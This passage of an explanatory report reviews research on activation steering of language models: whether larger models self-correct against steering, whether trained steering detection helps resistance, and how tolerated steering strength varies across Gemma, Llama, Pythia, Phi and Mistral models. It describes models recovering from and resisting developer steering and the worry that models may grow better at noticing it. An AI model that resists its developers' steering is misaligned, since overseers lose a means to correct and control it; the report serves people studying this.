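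*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, the forum essay with the caracara experiment, makes a different prediction. It argues that a model can recover from a weak push but a strong one can damage its abilities, and that the window between the two may close as models get better at noticing steering. The argument rests partly on an analogy with people, who can usually ignore a weak intrusive thought but function badly under a strong one, and partly on the self-corrections that McKenzie and colleagues observed and the author's own tests of Gemma 3. Two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, again gave narrower windows in larger models.

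In the discussion below the essay, the author offers a simpler explanation for the Gemma results. Larger models may store facts more redundantly, which would make a false fact harder to insert whether or not the model detects the attempt. Steering toward caution or calm doesn't have to overwrite a fact, so these tests provide little evidence about steering toward good traits.

McKenzie and colleagues provide better evidence of resistance, but they can't separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. Gemma 2 27B hardly ever corrected itself, so size alone doesn't guarantee self-correction. They warn that the same tendency could interfere with helpful steering, but they tested only steering toward irrelevant topics. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track when it went off topic raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. The wording of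 a system prompt may therefore shift the operating range, so a developer should run the sweep with the product's prompt.

Detecting steering doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report when someone was steering them. The best detected 95.5 percent of new concepts with no false alarms. But the trained models were easier to steer than before, by 4 to 25 percentage points on a set of factual questions.

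Steering may also become more effective as models get larger, then level off. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), 5 of 23 concepts were steerable in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion. These models are small by current standards. Anthropic's experiments on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview show that steering could still change a far more capable model in 2026, but they don't show how wide the operating range was.

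Model size alone doesn't determine the range of steering strengths a model tolerates. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Phi-3.5 Mini tolerated a broader range than Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, which have about twice as many parameters. A developer who moves to a new model, whether larger or smaller, has to repeat the sweep.
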